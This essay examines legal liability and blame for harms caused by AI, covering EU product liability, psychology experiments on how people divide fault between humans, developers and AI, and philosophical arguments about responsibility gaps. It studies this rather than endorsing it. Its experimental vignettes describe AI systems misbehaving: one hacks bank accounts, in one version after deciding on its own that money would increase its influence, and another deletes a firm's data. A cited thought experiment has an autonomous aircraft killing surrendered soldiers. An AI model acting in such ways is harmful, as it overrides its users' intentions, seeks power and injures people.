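The directive also requires a manufacturer to pay full compensation when a defect and a third party's act together caused the damage. The developer would therefore owe the patient the whole loss even if the nurse had been grossly careless. In the $100,000 example, a deployer that counted as the manufacturer of a defective AI could owe $90,000, the same as under joint and several liability.

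The victim's own fault, however, can reduce or cancel the payment, so a careless user affects the amount only when the user is also the victim. If a nurse ignores a warning on the screen, the patient's compensation stays the same, but a court may award less to a patient who ignores the same warning while using the program at home. This is fair if the purpose is to protect people from other people's mistakes, but it gives manufacturers a reason to sell directly to patients and fill the screen with warnings.

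Courts still have to decide whether the product was as safe as people were entitled to expect. A manufacturer can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. How that defence applies to an AI model's unpredictable errors may depend on what has to be discoverable, because it is much easier to know that a model sometimes makes dosing errors than to find the particular input that triggers one.

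The table shows how four arguments by a developer would fare under the three laws.

| Developer's argument | California | Colorado (discrimination cases) | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The AI acted on its own" | Barred | No excuse | No defence in itself |
| "Someone else should have caught the error" | Can reduce the developer's share | Can shift fault to the deployer | Does not reduce the payment, unless the victim was at fault |
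| "The customer misused the product" | Allowed as evidence | Complete defence if the developer did nothing to invite that use | Relevant if the use was not reasonably foreseeable |
| "A supplier's component failed" | Can shift fault to the supplier | Can shift fault to a supplier that counts as a developer | Developer still owes the full amount if it controlled the integration |

In Europe, a manufacturer that has paid an injured person can still try to recover money from the other liable companies under national law. A large company may have waived that right against a small software supplier by contract, and the directive makes such a waiver binding. National law may also let the manufacturer seek a contribution from a hospital whose staff were careless. The nurse's conduct could then matter, but in a separate dispute that does not affect what the patient receives.

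## How people divide blame between humans and AI in experiments

Jurors set the percentages of fault in most American trials, so the amount victims receive depends partly on how ordinary people divide blame. Psychologists study this with vignettes, short invented stories about a harm. They change a detail for some participants, such as who decided to break the law, and compare the blame ratings.

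### Team games and shared driving

In *Spreading the blame* (Gerstenberg and Lagnado, 2010), 69 people counted triangles in complicated diagrams, each in a team with three computer players. After every round, participants rated how responsible each player was for the team's win or loss. Some teams won if any player got the exact answer, some only if every player came close, and some if their combined error was small. The ratings depended on which rule the team played under. Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility best matched the ratings of 52 of the 69 participants. Under this measure, a player is less responsible the more things would have to change before that player's answer decided the result.

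In *Causal Responsibility and Counterfactuals*, Lagnado, Gerstenberg and Zultan (2013) proposed that people also consider how much a team seemed to need a player before the game began. They concluded that people do not just divide a fixed sum of responsibility among the players, which means the pie fallacy is not universal, at least in games.

Research on cars gave mixed results. In *Semi-Autonomous Cars*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, almost 5,000 people judged crashes in cars that a human and a machine drove together. When only one had made a mistake, people blamed that one more, whether human or machine. When both had made mistakes, people blamed the human more. Other researchers, whom Nguyen and colleagues cite, found that people blamed automated drivers more than human ones in every situation they tested.

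### One bank hack, three levels of autonomy

Carro and Lagnado ran five studies about the same crime, in which a widely used AI system hacks hundreds of accounts at an invented bank after an exchange with a user called Henry Brown. Participants rated how much each party caused the losses, how much blame it deserved, and how well it could have foreseen the losses. They also estimated how likely the losses would have been without that party. They gave each answer on a separate scale from 0 to 100.

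In the first study, 50 participants read the basic story, in which Brown asks only for money and the AI thinks of the hack. They gave the AI a mean causal rating of 80 and Brown 42. Of their explanations for these ratings, 26 per cent mentioned intention or foresight, 20 per cent autonomy, and 18 per cent that somebody had broken a rule.

The second study divided about 160 people among three versions. In the first, Brown orders the AI to hack the bank. In the second, Brown asks only for money and leaves the method to the AI. In the third, Brown only mentions wanting funds for a political campaign, and the AI concludes that money would increase its influence and chooses both the goal and the method.

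| What the AI chose | Brown: cause | Brown: blame | AI: cause | AI: blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (Brown ordered the hack) | 82 | 87 | 62 | 47 |
| The method | 51 | 50 | 80 | 74 |
| The goal and the method | 48 | 49 | 78 | 73 |

Almost all of the change came between the first two rows. An AI that wanted power for itself got no more blame than one that was trying to carry out a vague request. This fits better with the idea that people blame whoever chose the crime than with the idea that they simply blame AI systems more as the systems become more autonomous.

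### Swapping the human and the AI

In the third study, with 160 new participants, the AI gave the instructions and Brown did the hacking. When the AI ordered the hack, participants gave Brown a causal rating of 84 and the AI 56. When the AI asked only for money and Brown thought of hacking, the ratings were 93 for Brown and 27 for the AI.

Participants gave the higher rating to whoever did the hacking, except when a human had ordered an AI to do it. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see an AI that follows a criminal order as a tool, but see a human who follows one as free to refuse.

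Participants also judged humans more harshly than AI systems in the same role. A human who asked only for money got a causal rating of 51 and a blame rating of 50, while an AI that made the same request got 27 and 26. One possible explanation is that people think a human who hacks a bank after a vague request would have found a reason to do it anyway.

### Adding the developer

The fourth study, again with 160 recruits, added the AI's developer. In the version where Brown orders the hack, the developer had found in testing that the AI could suggest attacks on banks but released it anyway to beat competitors. In the version where the AI chooses the method, the developer had not done enough security testing to find this out.

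Participants gave the developer nearly the same blame in both versions, 78 and 82, although the developer knew about the danger in only one. This is surprising if knowledge matters as much as most philosophers think, but the versions also differed in another way: Brown behaved much worse in the one where the developer knew. In that version, participants thought the developer could foresee the losses better than Brown, who had ordered the crime, yet they blamed Brown more.

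When the AI chose the method and the story included the developer, Brown's causal rating was 38. Carro and Lagnado compare this with his rating of 51 in the second study and conclude that the developer's presence reduced it. The AI's rating did not change significantly.

The comparison between the second and fourth studies is weaker than it looks, because the second study's vignette had a paragraph about Brown's political ambitions that the fourth's lacked. The first study's vignette also lacked that paragraph. From the first study to the fourth, Brown's causal rating fell from 42 to 38, which is well within what chance could produce in samples of this size. Brown's blame fell from 45 to 36, which could also be chance. However, the fourth study's vignette added that Brown had gone grocery shopping and left the AI unsupervised. That should have raised Brown's ratings, so it may have hidden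 part of a real drop.

### Splitting the AI in two

The fifth study gives the most direct evidence about grouping. Its 160 participants read about the language model and the agentic tool as separate parts. When Brown asked only for money, the model directed the tool to hack the accounts, and the tool took customers' credentials and transferred the funds.

Brown's mean causal rating fell from 50.9 when the AI was a single system to 25.0 when it was split, although the ratings were on separate scales, so Brown's did not have to fall. Brown's foreseeability rating also fell, from 42 to 18, although Brown had made the same request and knew no less about what might follow.

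The table compares the four versions in which Brown asked only for money.

| Version | Participants | Brown: cause | Brown: blame | AI: cause | AI: blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One AI (first study) | 50 | 42 | 45 | 80 | 78 |
| One AI, with the campaign paragraph | 56 | 51 | 50 | 80 | 74 |
| One AI and its developer | 78 | 38 | 36 | 73 | 68 |
| AI split into model and tool | 80 | 25 | 28 | Model 69, tool 78 | Model 70, tool 79 |

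The split version also left out the campaign paragraph, so the first row is again the closer comparison. Against that row, Brown's causal rating falls by 17 points instead of 26. The 17-point drop is still about three times the standard error (the typical size of a chance difference between such samples), so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

The difference could still have a cause other than grouping. Carro and Lagnado did not randomly assign people to read about one AI or about a model and a tool, because the two versions belonged to separate studies. Participants averaged about 37 years old in the first study and 45 in the fifth. The version with a model and a tool also described the hack in more detail and said that the tool had acted "autonomously". A cleaner experiment would give everyone the same story and vary only the questionnaire, so that some people rated "the AI" and others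 rated the model and the tool.

Carro and Lagnado report that splitting the AI also lowered its causal rating, from 79.5 to 68.7, but the second figure is the rating for the language model alone. The tool was rated 78.4, almost the same as the undivided AI, and the average of the two parts is 73.5. The AI's rating therefore fell much less than Brown's.

Carro and Lagnado explain Brown's lower rating by citing earlier evidence that people hold each agent less responsible when several agents' actions overdetermine an outcome. That explanation does not fit this story, in which neither the model nor the tool could have caused the losses alone. Participants seem to have understood this, since on average they put the likelihood of the losses at only 24 out of 100 without the model and 21 without the tool. They put it at 31 without Brown, compared with 41 in the second study and 38 in the first.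 If anything, then, they thought Brown made more difference here than in the earlier studies, so Brown's lower causal rating did not come from a belief that Brown mattered less to the outcome.

The formulas also fail to explain why splitting the AI helped Brown only when Brown had not chosen the crime. When Brown ordered the hack, participants gave Brown a causal rating of 89 with a split AI and 82 with a single one. Splitting the AI would lower Brown's Shapley value whether or not Brown chose the crime, because both parts of the AI were necessary either way. It would not change Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility in either case.

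### Does blame for one party reduce blame for another?

One possible explanation is that people treat blame as a fixed total even when the scales don't require it. Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025) found a pattern like this in *Who's to Blame?*. Across three studies, 628 people judged harms to which a human and a machine had each contributed independently, in settings such as driving, medicine and war. Participants blamed the party that had broken a rule more than the party that had followed the rules, whether the rule-breaker was the human or the machine. In the third study, blame for one party fell as blame for the other rose, whichever of them was the machine.

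If a machine breaks a rule, a human who followed the rules may look like a bystander whose conduct had little to do with the harm. People who see the human this way would assign the human less blame without assuming that the total amount of blame is fixed, so the reduction need not reflect the pie fallacy.

The way researchers ask about blame can also create an apparent shift in it. Joo, a social psychologist, studied whether people blame an AI more when it seems to have a human-like mind, and gave some participants the AI's name, age, height and hobby. Scimex's *We're more likely to blame AI for moral misdeeds* reports that people who saw a more human-like mind in the AI blamed it more. They also blamed the company behind the AI less, but only when they had to divide blame among the parties, not when they rated each party separately. A verdict form that asks for shares adding up to 100%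 could produce the same drop in a real trial, even among jurors who think the company is no less blameworthy.

Brown's ratings show that the blame people assign to one party can change even when they rate each party separately. But *In the loop, out of sync* (2026) describes two experiments, similar to the dosing case, in which one party's fault did not reduce the blame given to another. In the scenario, an AI system that sorts hospital patients by urgency wrongly gives someone low priority, and the patient dies. The 780 participants judged the system, the nurse who operated it, the IT staff who designed it and the board that commissioned it.

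Ratings of all three human parties changed when the system ran without the nurse, and the nurse's changed most. Ratings hardly differed between a nurse who had to approve each decision and one who only watched and stepped in when necessary. This is awkward for regulators who treat approval as much stronger oversight than watching, because the public may not see the difference.

The second experiment also varied the quality of the design. In the better version, the system responded to the considerations staff would find decisive, and at least one person understood its abilities and limits. Participants held the IT staff and the board more responsible when the design was poor, though the effects were small. Their ratings of the nurse's responsibility did not change significantly. Since every version named the same four parties, this suggests that people can hold designers more responsible without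 holding the nurse less responsible.

### Mock jurors who could not blame the AI

Nguyen and colleagues varied who could bear blame, whereas the experiments so far varied the story or the list of contributors. They first trained 199 mock jurors to recognise legally relevant fault, meaning careless conduct that made a difference to the harm and could foreseeably lead to harm of that kind. Each juror then judged two of four stories, about a fake kidnapping, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and some deleted business data.

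Jurors divided the fault with the AI included in the first phase and without it in the second. In the third, they learned rules for converting fault into money, then divided the fault again while an on-screen calculator showed what each party would pay or receive.

In the first phase, 69 of the 190 jurors (36 per cent) whose answers passed the attention checks for both stories gave the AI some fault at least once. The rest never blamed it, although they could have. Jurors blamed the AI in almost 40 per cent of their judgements about the manuscript and the data, but in only about 16 per cent of those about the kidnapping and 10 per cent of those about the diet. By design, the deployer contributed to the harm in the manuscript and data stories but not in the other two. Jurors were therefore more willing to blame the AI in the stories where its deployer had also done something wrong, although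 the stories differed in other ways too.

Jurors disagreed about whether the AI was a separate contributor. One gave it 65 per cent of the fault for deleting the data and saw no reason to blame its company separately, because the company "wasn't directly involved in the deletion". Another gave the AI 35 per cent but added that it could delete files only if the deployer's settings allowed this.

These differences had little to do with how human-like jurors found the AI systems they used in daily life. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023), in *Blaming Humans and Machines*, offer another explanation. In three studies with 1,153 participants, people's blame for a machine depended on whether they thought blaming it was a suitable response to the harm. Unfairness and harmfulness increased blame for designers and users but had little or no effect on blame for the machine. If this explanation is right,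 a judge who tells jurors that an AI cannot be at fault changes one of the main factors in their blame.

### Why the estimate runs from 27 to 73 per cent

Nguyen and colleagues call it "blame leakage" when the AI's share goes to the victim or the user instead of the deployer. They measured it against two standards for what the new division would be without leakage.

Under the absolute standard, the deployer should take the AI's entire share, and everyone else's should stay the same. Of the 97 divisions in which jurors had blamed the AI, 71 (73 per cent) leaked by this standard. The leak went to the user in 31 cases, to the victim in 23 and to both in 17.

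Under the proportional standard, the remaining parties' shares should stay in the same ratio. If the AI had a% of the fault, each of the other shares should be multiplied by 100/(100 − a). For example, when the AI's share is 20 per cent, a victim's share of 16 per cent should become 20, and only an increase beyond 20 counts as leakage. By this measure, 10 divisions leaked to the victim, 13 to the user and 3 to both, a total of 26 out of 95 (27 per cent). Two divisions are missing because they gave the AI all the fault, which left no other shares to scale up.

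Both calculations ignored small changes, those of no more than one percentage point or a tenth of the AI's original share, whichever was larger.

The range from 27 to 73 per cent therefore comes from the choice of standard, and a larger sample would not narrow it much. People who think a company should answer for its AI as it would for an employee will prefer the higher figure, while those who think the AI should drop out of the comparison will prefer the lower one. Both figures leave out the jurors who never blamed the AI. Across all 389 usable divisions, leakage occurred in about 18 per cent by the absolute standard and 7 per cent by the proportional one.

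### What the liability thresholds did

In the third phase, a third of the jurors learned only rules under which payments rise and fall smoothly with fault. Each of the others learned one of four rules with a threshold. Two of these rules barred victims from recovering damages, one if they were at all to blame and the other if they were at least half to blame. The other two made a deployer jointly and severally liable, one at any level of fault and the other only from 51 per cent. Nguyen and colleagues predicted that jurors would move their percentages across a threshold to help the victim.

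Jurors who knew about a threshold changed their division of blame enough to cross it in 10 of 258 cases, and 9 of those 10 changes helped the victim. In the comparison group, which did not know about the thresholds, 3 of 131 divisions crossed one. None of the four rules had a statistically significant effect on its own. With all four combined, knowing about a threshold made a result on the victim's side of it 3.9 percentage points more likely (95 per cent confidence interval 0.3 to 7.6).

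The jurors who crossed the threshold did not mention money. One reduced the victim's fault from 50 to 49 per cent, just enough for the victim to recover some damages, and called this a "small adjustment". Another raised the deployer's fault from 10 to 51 per cent after assuming that the company had assured the user that the manuscript would be safe, a detail that was not in the story. Both moved their figures only as far as they needed to cross the threshold, which suggests that they had not honestly reconsidered, though they may have.

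Nguyen and colleagues conclude that lawmakers could make careless deployers and users of generative AI jointly and severally liable without much risk that jurors would invent fault to get victims paid. The experiment tested this fairly well for the rule that makes a deployer liable at any level of fault. In 88 per cent of the relevant divisions, jurors had given the deployer no fault in the second phase, so they could have invented some, but hardly any did. The experiment tested the rule that bars claims by victims who are at all to blame less well, because only 23 per cent of the relevant divisions were close enough to the threshold. Jurors also saw their previous answers before each new division, which may have encouraged consistency.

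The proposal would protect victims when blame moves to a user who cannot pay, but not when it moves to the victims themselves.

### Autonomy and broken rules

People in these experiments may have been judging who acted freely and who broke a rule, rather than responding to the grouping itself. The different groupings may have changed their impressions of both. Brown's rating fell after the split only in the version where the AI had chosen the crime. A reader of that version learns how one part of the AI planned the theft and directed the other, which makes the AI seem more deliberate and Brown more remote. When Brown had ordered the theft, the same detail did not make Brown look any more innocent.

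Nguyen and colleagues' jurors also seem to have relied on such considerations. Before dividing the fault, they answered yes-or-no questions about whether each party had caused the harm, intended it, had a duty to prevent it and could have prevented it. The researchers then compared pairs of parties that had both caused the harm unintentionally. When jurors attributed more of the duty and ability to prevent the harm to one party, they assigned it at least as much fault as the other in 84 per cent of pairs, compared with about 58 per cent if the shares were randomly shuffled. But when jurors gave identical answers about two parties, the parties' shares were within ten percentage points of each other only 37 per cent of the time. Duties and abilities therefore explain how people rank the parties much better than they explain the exact percentages, and a threshold of 51 per cent depends on those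 percentages.

In *Hazardous machinery*, Dawtry and Callan found that participants blamed a machine more when it was called an "autonomous robot", but blamed the humans responsible for it about as much either way. If calling a machine autonomous doesn't reduce blame for the humans, the word "autonomously" in the split vignette probably can't explain Brown's lower rating by itself. However, the humans in that study had a duty to keep the machine safe, whereas Brown had only made a vague request. People may treat a machine's autonomy as an excuse for humans who already seemed to have done little wrong.

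If this is right, the dependence on grouping is less irrational than it looks, because people are trying to respond to facts that matter. But it can still mislead them. In the dosing case, the nurse's lawyer could say that the model "interpreted" the record and "instructed" the calculator, while the vendor's lawyer could call the same software a calculation aid. Neither description would change what the software did or how much time the nurse had to check the dose.

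### From ratings to verdicts

Even a perfect experiment on grouping would not show which rating of Brown was correct. If people blame Brown less after reading about two components, they may have been too harsh before or may be too lenient now. Agreement among most people would not show which, since they could share the same bias.

Experimenters could at least test whether people stand by the difference by showing them both versions. Each of Carro and Lagnado's participants read only one, so nobody had to explain why Brown deserved less blame when the AI had two parts. If people who read both said that Brown's blame should be the same, the original difference would be a mistake by their own standards. Nguyen and colleagues' jurors saw their first answers when they revised them, so a juror who moved the AI's share to the victim did so knowingly. The change is therefore less likely to have been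 a slip, though it may still be unfair.

Killoran and Park (2026), in *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, deny that AI systems can be responsible, but they think investigators can learn from the reasons people give for blaming AI. Complaints that a system would not let people intervene point to a decision to take control away from staff, and complaints that nobody knows how it works point to poor explanation or design. On this view, the 35 per cent of the blame that a juror gives an AI for deleting files is a reason to examine the deployer's settings. Killoran and Park have not shown that such complaints usually identify the source of the problem, and people may blame an AI only because they have never heard of the company that built it.

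A trial would also differ from all of these experiments. Nguyen and colleagues' participants had at least a bachelor's degree, worked alone and read one paragraph about each harm. Jurors hear witnesses, listen to lawyers argue about how to describe the events, and deliberate together. Deliberation might correct an individual's reaction to wording, or one persuasive juror might spread it to the rest. Jurors also rarely choose which parties to list or how to group them, because whoever drafts the verdict form does this before deliberation begins. The list in *Benavides* left out Autopilot.

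## The responsibility-gap argument, premise by premise

The shares of fault on a verdict form can always be made to add up to 100 per cent, even if nobody listed on it deserves blame. Some philosophers argue that AI systems will cause more and more harms for which nobody deserves blame. In the original dosing case, the developer is to blame because it released the product without testing it properly. A better candidate for a harm without blame is a learning version of the case, in which a carefully tested assistant keeps adjusting itself to the hospital's records and picks up an error that neither the developer nor the nurse could have noticed.

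Da Silva (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps*, says such a gap exists when people can't assign as much responsibility for a harm under the leading theories as intuitively seems warranted. The gap is total if nobody is responsible, and partial if some people are responsible but not enough. A storm that destroys a house leaves no gap, even if the owner wants someone to blame, because it would be unreasonable to expect anyone to be morally responsible for it.

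Three labels in the numbered arguments below mark premises that bear on whether the arguments represent causes as a single line. *Link* marks a premise about a chain or connection between a person and an outcome, *distance* marks one about how far a person is from the outcome, and *one at a time* marks one about a candidate for blame taken separately from the others.

### Machines that keep learning

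Matthias, in *The responsibility gap* (2004), named the problem and argued roughly as follows:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose freely among alternatives.
2. When a machine keeps learning in use, its maker loses control over it, and part of that control passes to the machine and its surroundings. (*distance*)
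3. The operator often cannot predict or supervise the machine well enough to have control either. (*one at a time*)
4. So for a growing class of machine actions, nobody has enough control to be responsible.

With an ordinary product, the instructions transfer control from the maker to the user. If a candle burns down a house in normal use, the person who lit it is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. Instructions can't transfer control of a learning machine in the same way, because no manual can list everything it will do. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, who then misses an important meeting. The manufacturer might prove that waiting times will eventually approach the best possible average, but could not have predicted or prevented that particular wait. Such a lift learns by trial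 and error, so some errors are part of how it works.

Matthias describes the loss of control as gradual. A conventional programmer writes every instruction, but someone who trains a neural network can only infer what it has learned by testing it. Someone who uses one program to evolve another puts a further layer of code between themselves and the product. The distance in the second premise is also physical, because a machine that moves about on its own removes the "spatial link" with its designer, who may not learn of a fault until much later.

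Matthias counts people as responsible if others can properly ask them for an explanation, resent them or praise them, and mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together. The gap covers all of these because Matthias thinks they all require control. Matthias defines the gap as total, since "nobody" has enough control, but also says that an operator with reduced control bears "less or no responsibility", which allows partial gaps.

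Matthias accepts that some accidents are nobody's fault. If a technician on Earth loses a remote-controlled Mars rover in a sandstorm, with signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, society bears the loss. He worries that learning machines will make such cases common, and that society depends on these machines too much to give them up.

### Weapons that choose their own targets

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft has not malfunctioned. It may have calculated, for instance, that guarding prisoners would cost too much. Sparrow asks whom to try for the war crime, and argues:

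1. It is wrong to use a weapon in war if there is typically nobody whom others can justly hold responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. The programmers are not responsible, unless they were negligent. Buyers who knew the weapon's limits accepted the risk, and the programmers could neither predict nor control its choices. (*link*, *one at a time*)
3. The commanding officer is not responsible, because orders influence an autonomous weapon but do not determine what it does. (*one at a time*)
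4. The weapon is not responsible, because it cannot suffer and so nobody can punish it. (*one at a time*)
5. So nobody is responsible, and using such weapons is wrong.

Sparrow's second premise is that the system's autonomy breaks the connection between the programmers and the results. He says blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home. He admits in an endnote that this is an oversimplification, since people who assist an autonomous agent or create its circumstances can share some responsibility. But he still thinks that because the agent is the author of its own acts, others can't be responsible for them.

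The missing responsibility is moral and legal, and Sparrow tests for it by asking whether punishment would make sense. Sparrow also thinks that grieving relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and for what reasons, so answerability is missing too, which makes the gap total.

Sparrow expects that requiring a human to approve each attack would avoid the problem for a while, until combat becomes too fast for people. Even while humans approve attacks, a pilot might rely on an AI to label other aircraft as friends or enemies. Sparrow asks whether we could still hold the pilot responsible for acting on a wrong label. The same question arises about a nurse who relies on a screen.

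Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who are independent enough that their commanders do not control them but not mature enough to be responsible for what they do. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025) uses the same comparison to reach the opposite conclusion. If an officer gives a child a gun and the child kills civilians, most people would hold the officer responsible, because the officer knew that something terrible might happen and that nobody could control it. This seems more natural than Sparrow's conclusion, but arming a child is wrong even if nobody gets hurt, so the example doesn't show that an officer who uses a carefully tested weapon is equally responsible.

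Others reject the way Sparrow rules out the candidates. Schulzke argues in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* that the military chain of command distributes responsibility among its members. Champagne and Tonkens suggest in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare* that a person of high standing could give a "blank check", accepting responsibility in advance for whatever the weapon does. Relatives would then have someone to question, but it is less clear that they would have anyone to blame. Da Silva discusses a dilemma for similar proposals about commanders and chief executives. If they were already blameworthy, there was no gap to fill, and if they were not, accepting the consequences does not make them blameworthy.

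### People looking for someone to punish

Danaher, in *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016), separates compensation from punishment. If nobody was careless, a strict-liability rule or an insurance fund can still pay the victim. Neither can make anyone deserve punishment, which on Danaher's account requires a person to have intended the harm or to have been reckless or grossly negligent. Danaher's own premises, slightly shortened, are:

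1. When an agent causes a morally harmful outcome, people look to blame and punish that agent or someone responsible for it, and many philosophers think they are right to.
2. As robots spread, they will cause more such outcomes.
3. So people will look to punish robots, or associated people such as their makers.
4. Neither the robots nor those people will be fitting targets. (*link*, *distance*, *one at a time*)
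5. If people look for a fitting target and there is none, there is a retribution gap.
6. So the spread of robots will open a retribution gap.

The fourth premise covers both kinds of gap. A robot's independence may "break the link" with its makers completely, which leaves a total gap. Or it may only weaken the link, leaving it "attenuated", which creates a partial gap where a large team of programmers deserves a little blame for a grave harm.

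Danaher supports the first premise with experiments in which people punish rule-breakers even at a cost to themselves, and in proportion to how blameworthy they seem. When the mock jurors divided fault for harms involving generative AI, nearly two-thirds never blamed the AI, and those who did often moved its share to the victim or the user once they could no longer blame it. This fits Danaher's fear that people will find scapegoats, although the jurors were dividing fault rather than handing out punishment. Danaher also worries that people will lose respect for the law if they see nobody punished.

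People might be satisfied with punishing the robot, much as Basil Fawlty thrashes his broken-down car with a branch in the comedy *Fawlty Towers*. Danaher replies that this would only trick people into thinking they had found a culprit, and that manufacturers could design robots to attract blame that the manufacturers deserved.

Danaher's conclusion is weaker than Sparrow's in one respect. His retribution gap is a mismatch between the punishment people want and the punishment anyone deserves. As he admits, people who think that only the deserving should be punished can deny that anything has gone wrong, because no deserving person has escaped punishment.

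### Groups whose members fall short

Gaps can also arise without any machines. In an example of Philip Pettit's that Da Silva discusses, a three-member committee at an employee-owned firm must decide whether to cut pay to fund safety measures. Under its rules, the cut goes ahead if a majority answers yes to each of three questions. Suppose the questions and votes are these:

| | Is the danger serious? | Would the measures work? | Can staff afford the cut? | Does this member support the cut? |
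|---|---|---|---|---|
| First member | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Second member | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Third member | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | The cut goes ahead |

Every member opposes the cut, yet the committee imposes it. An employee who feels wronged by the decision can't find a member who supported it. The general argument is:

1. A group sometimes causes a harm for which it seems that someone should be fully responsible.
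2. Each member has an excuse or is responsible for only part of the harm. (*one at a time*)
3. Even together, the members are less responsible than the harm seems to require.
4. So there is a shortfall, unless the group itself is responsible.

The missing responsibility is blameworthiness, and the gap is often partial. In Pettit's other example, the *Herald of Free Enterprise* disaster, some individuals were at fault, but their fault did not seem enough to account for the deaths. Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees focus on total gaps, or "responsibility voids", in which no individual is responsible, and sort them by what is missing, such as a causal contribution or knowledge. Da Silva lists Braham and van Hees among those who think such voids are rare or less troubling than others suppose.

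Stephanie Collins describes "holes" where we cannot assign to collectives all the responsibility we instinctively want to. She distinguishes these from duty gaps, in which nobody is obliged to do something that needs doing. A duty gap is easier to fill because someone can take on a duty, such as making ferries safer, without having been to blame for the last disaster.

Pettit proposes holding the company responsible. *Responsibility Incorporated* (2007) argues that companies can face significant choices, recognise the value of their options and choose accordingly, and that members may have excuses the company lacks. *The Phantom Menace of the Responsibility Deficit* accepts that companies can be morally responsible but argues that we should not treat them as such, because doing so conflicts with liberal values and achieves nothing useful that we could not achieve in other ways.

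The third premise treats responsibility as something that can be added up, and Pettit calls the shortfall a deficit in the moral accounts. Anyone who rejects the pie fallacy will object to the adding, but a partial gap does not require a sum. Sebastian Köhler and colleagues, whose definition Da Silva builds on, compare how far it is fitting to hold each individual to account with how far it seems fitting to hold someone to account. There is a gap if every individual falls short of the second level.

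### Control over the risk

Critics of Matthias and Sparrow deny that people need control over an outcome to be responsible for it. Johannes Himmelreich argues, as Oimann and Tollon report in *Responsibility Gaps and Technology* (2025), that a commander who cannot control the harm an autonomous weapon does can still control the risk of harm. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* gives the example of a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. The driver could not steer during the seizure, but knew the danger and chose to drive.

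Matthias anticipates part of this objection. Even if 97 per cent of lifts work almost perfectly, errors are still possible, so Matthias thinks the statistic cannot settle who is responsible for one. A manufacturer might be responsible for selling lifts without a proper warning, but Matthias calls that a different point. Sparrow considers an officer who fires long-range artillery, accepting that shells may miss. He replies that an autonomous weapon selects its own targets, so it isn't merely inaccurate, but concedes that the nature of this difference remains "somewhat mysterious".

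The driver example is a serious problem for both replies, since most people would hold the driver responsible for the cyclist's injury and not just for setting out. But the driver took an unreasonable risk. If the hospital in the learning version had good evidence that the assistant made fewer mistakes than its staff, it should still have to explain its decision because it controlled the risk, but it is hard to see why it would deserve blame. The objection therefore removes the gap when someone took an unreasonable risk. When nobody did, defenders of the gap still have to explain why the overdose differs from the loss of the Mars rover.

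### Foreseeable kinds of harm

A related objection concerns knowledge. Nobody can predict when or where a self-driving car will crash, but *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* points out that the kinds of accident are limited and familiar. An owner knows, or should know, that the car might hit a cyclist. Courts apply a similar test and face the same difficulty in deciding how broadly to describe the harm.

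Peter Königs argues that manufacturers, programmers and operators who are negligent, reckless or malicious remain blameworthy however autonomous their system is. In *“Responsibility” Plus “Gap” Equals “Problem”* (2025), Champagne replies that this misunderstands autonomy. Champagne makes another *link* claim, that a truly autonomous robot's actions are "causally uncoupled" from its origin, so its makers could not foresee or limit what it does, however careful they were. But Champagne uses "autonomy" only for something like free will, and says that nobody has yet built a robot that makes its own decisions. The reply therefore supports the responsibility-gap argument only for machines that, by Champagne's account, do not yet exist.

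Danaher has a better reply, because it applies to less exotic machines. Calling it grossly negligent to release any highly autonomous machine that might cause harm would hold its makers to a standard we do not apply to the makers of other useful devices. It would also be unfair if the machine did something its designers could not reasonably have expected. On this view, a maker's ordinary negligence could justify compensation without justifying retributive punishment, so the objection might close the compensation gap but leave the retribution gap open.

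*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* concedes that there may be a responsibility gap when nobody could have foreseen the consequences. It also attributes accidents with autonomous systems to a "long chain of events", from demand and funding to programming and use, and calls the user the most obvious culprit. So critics of the gap also describe chains of events and look for a single person to blame.

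### Being responsible and holding responsible

Oimann and Tollon trace much of the disagreement to an older question about what makes someone responsible. Some philosophers think we should hold people responsible only if they already are responsible, and that this depends on capacities such as control. Others, following P. F. Strawson's 1962 paper *Freedom and Resentment*, think our practices of resenting, blaming and praising determine who is responsible.

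| | There is a responsibility gap | There is no responsibility gap |
|---|---|---|
| Being responsible comes first | Sparrow, Heather Roff | Danaher, Himmelreich, Steven Kraaijeveld |
| Holding responsible comes first | Nobody they found | Daniel Tigard, Mark Coeckelbergh |

The empty cell makes sense because, if responsibility depends on our practices, a new technology may force us to change them but can less easily leave us with no answer. Danaher's place in the table is doubtful. Oimann and Tollon say that a retribution gap need not be a responsibility gap, but Danaher also says that sufficiently independent robots will cause harms for which neither they nor their creators are morally responsible.

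The choice also affects how much experiments on blame can prove. If practices come first, people's tendency to blame a user less when an AI has two parts could be evidence about how responsible the user is. Strawson's followers usually add that blame must be fitting. Otherwise, young children would become responsible once most people blamed them. This requirement lets Strawson's followers dismiss some reactions as mistakes, but they still have to say which reactions are mistaken.

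Tigard also argues that responsibility has several forms, so people who cannot find anyone to blame may still find someone who must explain what happened. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) distinguish four responsibility gaps, including one in culpability and one in the public's ability to get reasons for decisions. Da Silva warns against treating these as one problem. An AI system that explained its recommendations might help the patient understand the overdose without giving the patient anyone to blame.

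### Whether a gap would matter

Königs grants that gaps may occur but sees little reason to worry about them. The concern he finds most compelling is that people who cannot be blamed have less reason to prevent harm. But if a gap arises only when nobody was careless or malicious, people can still expect blame for carelessness, so they still have a reason to take care.

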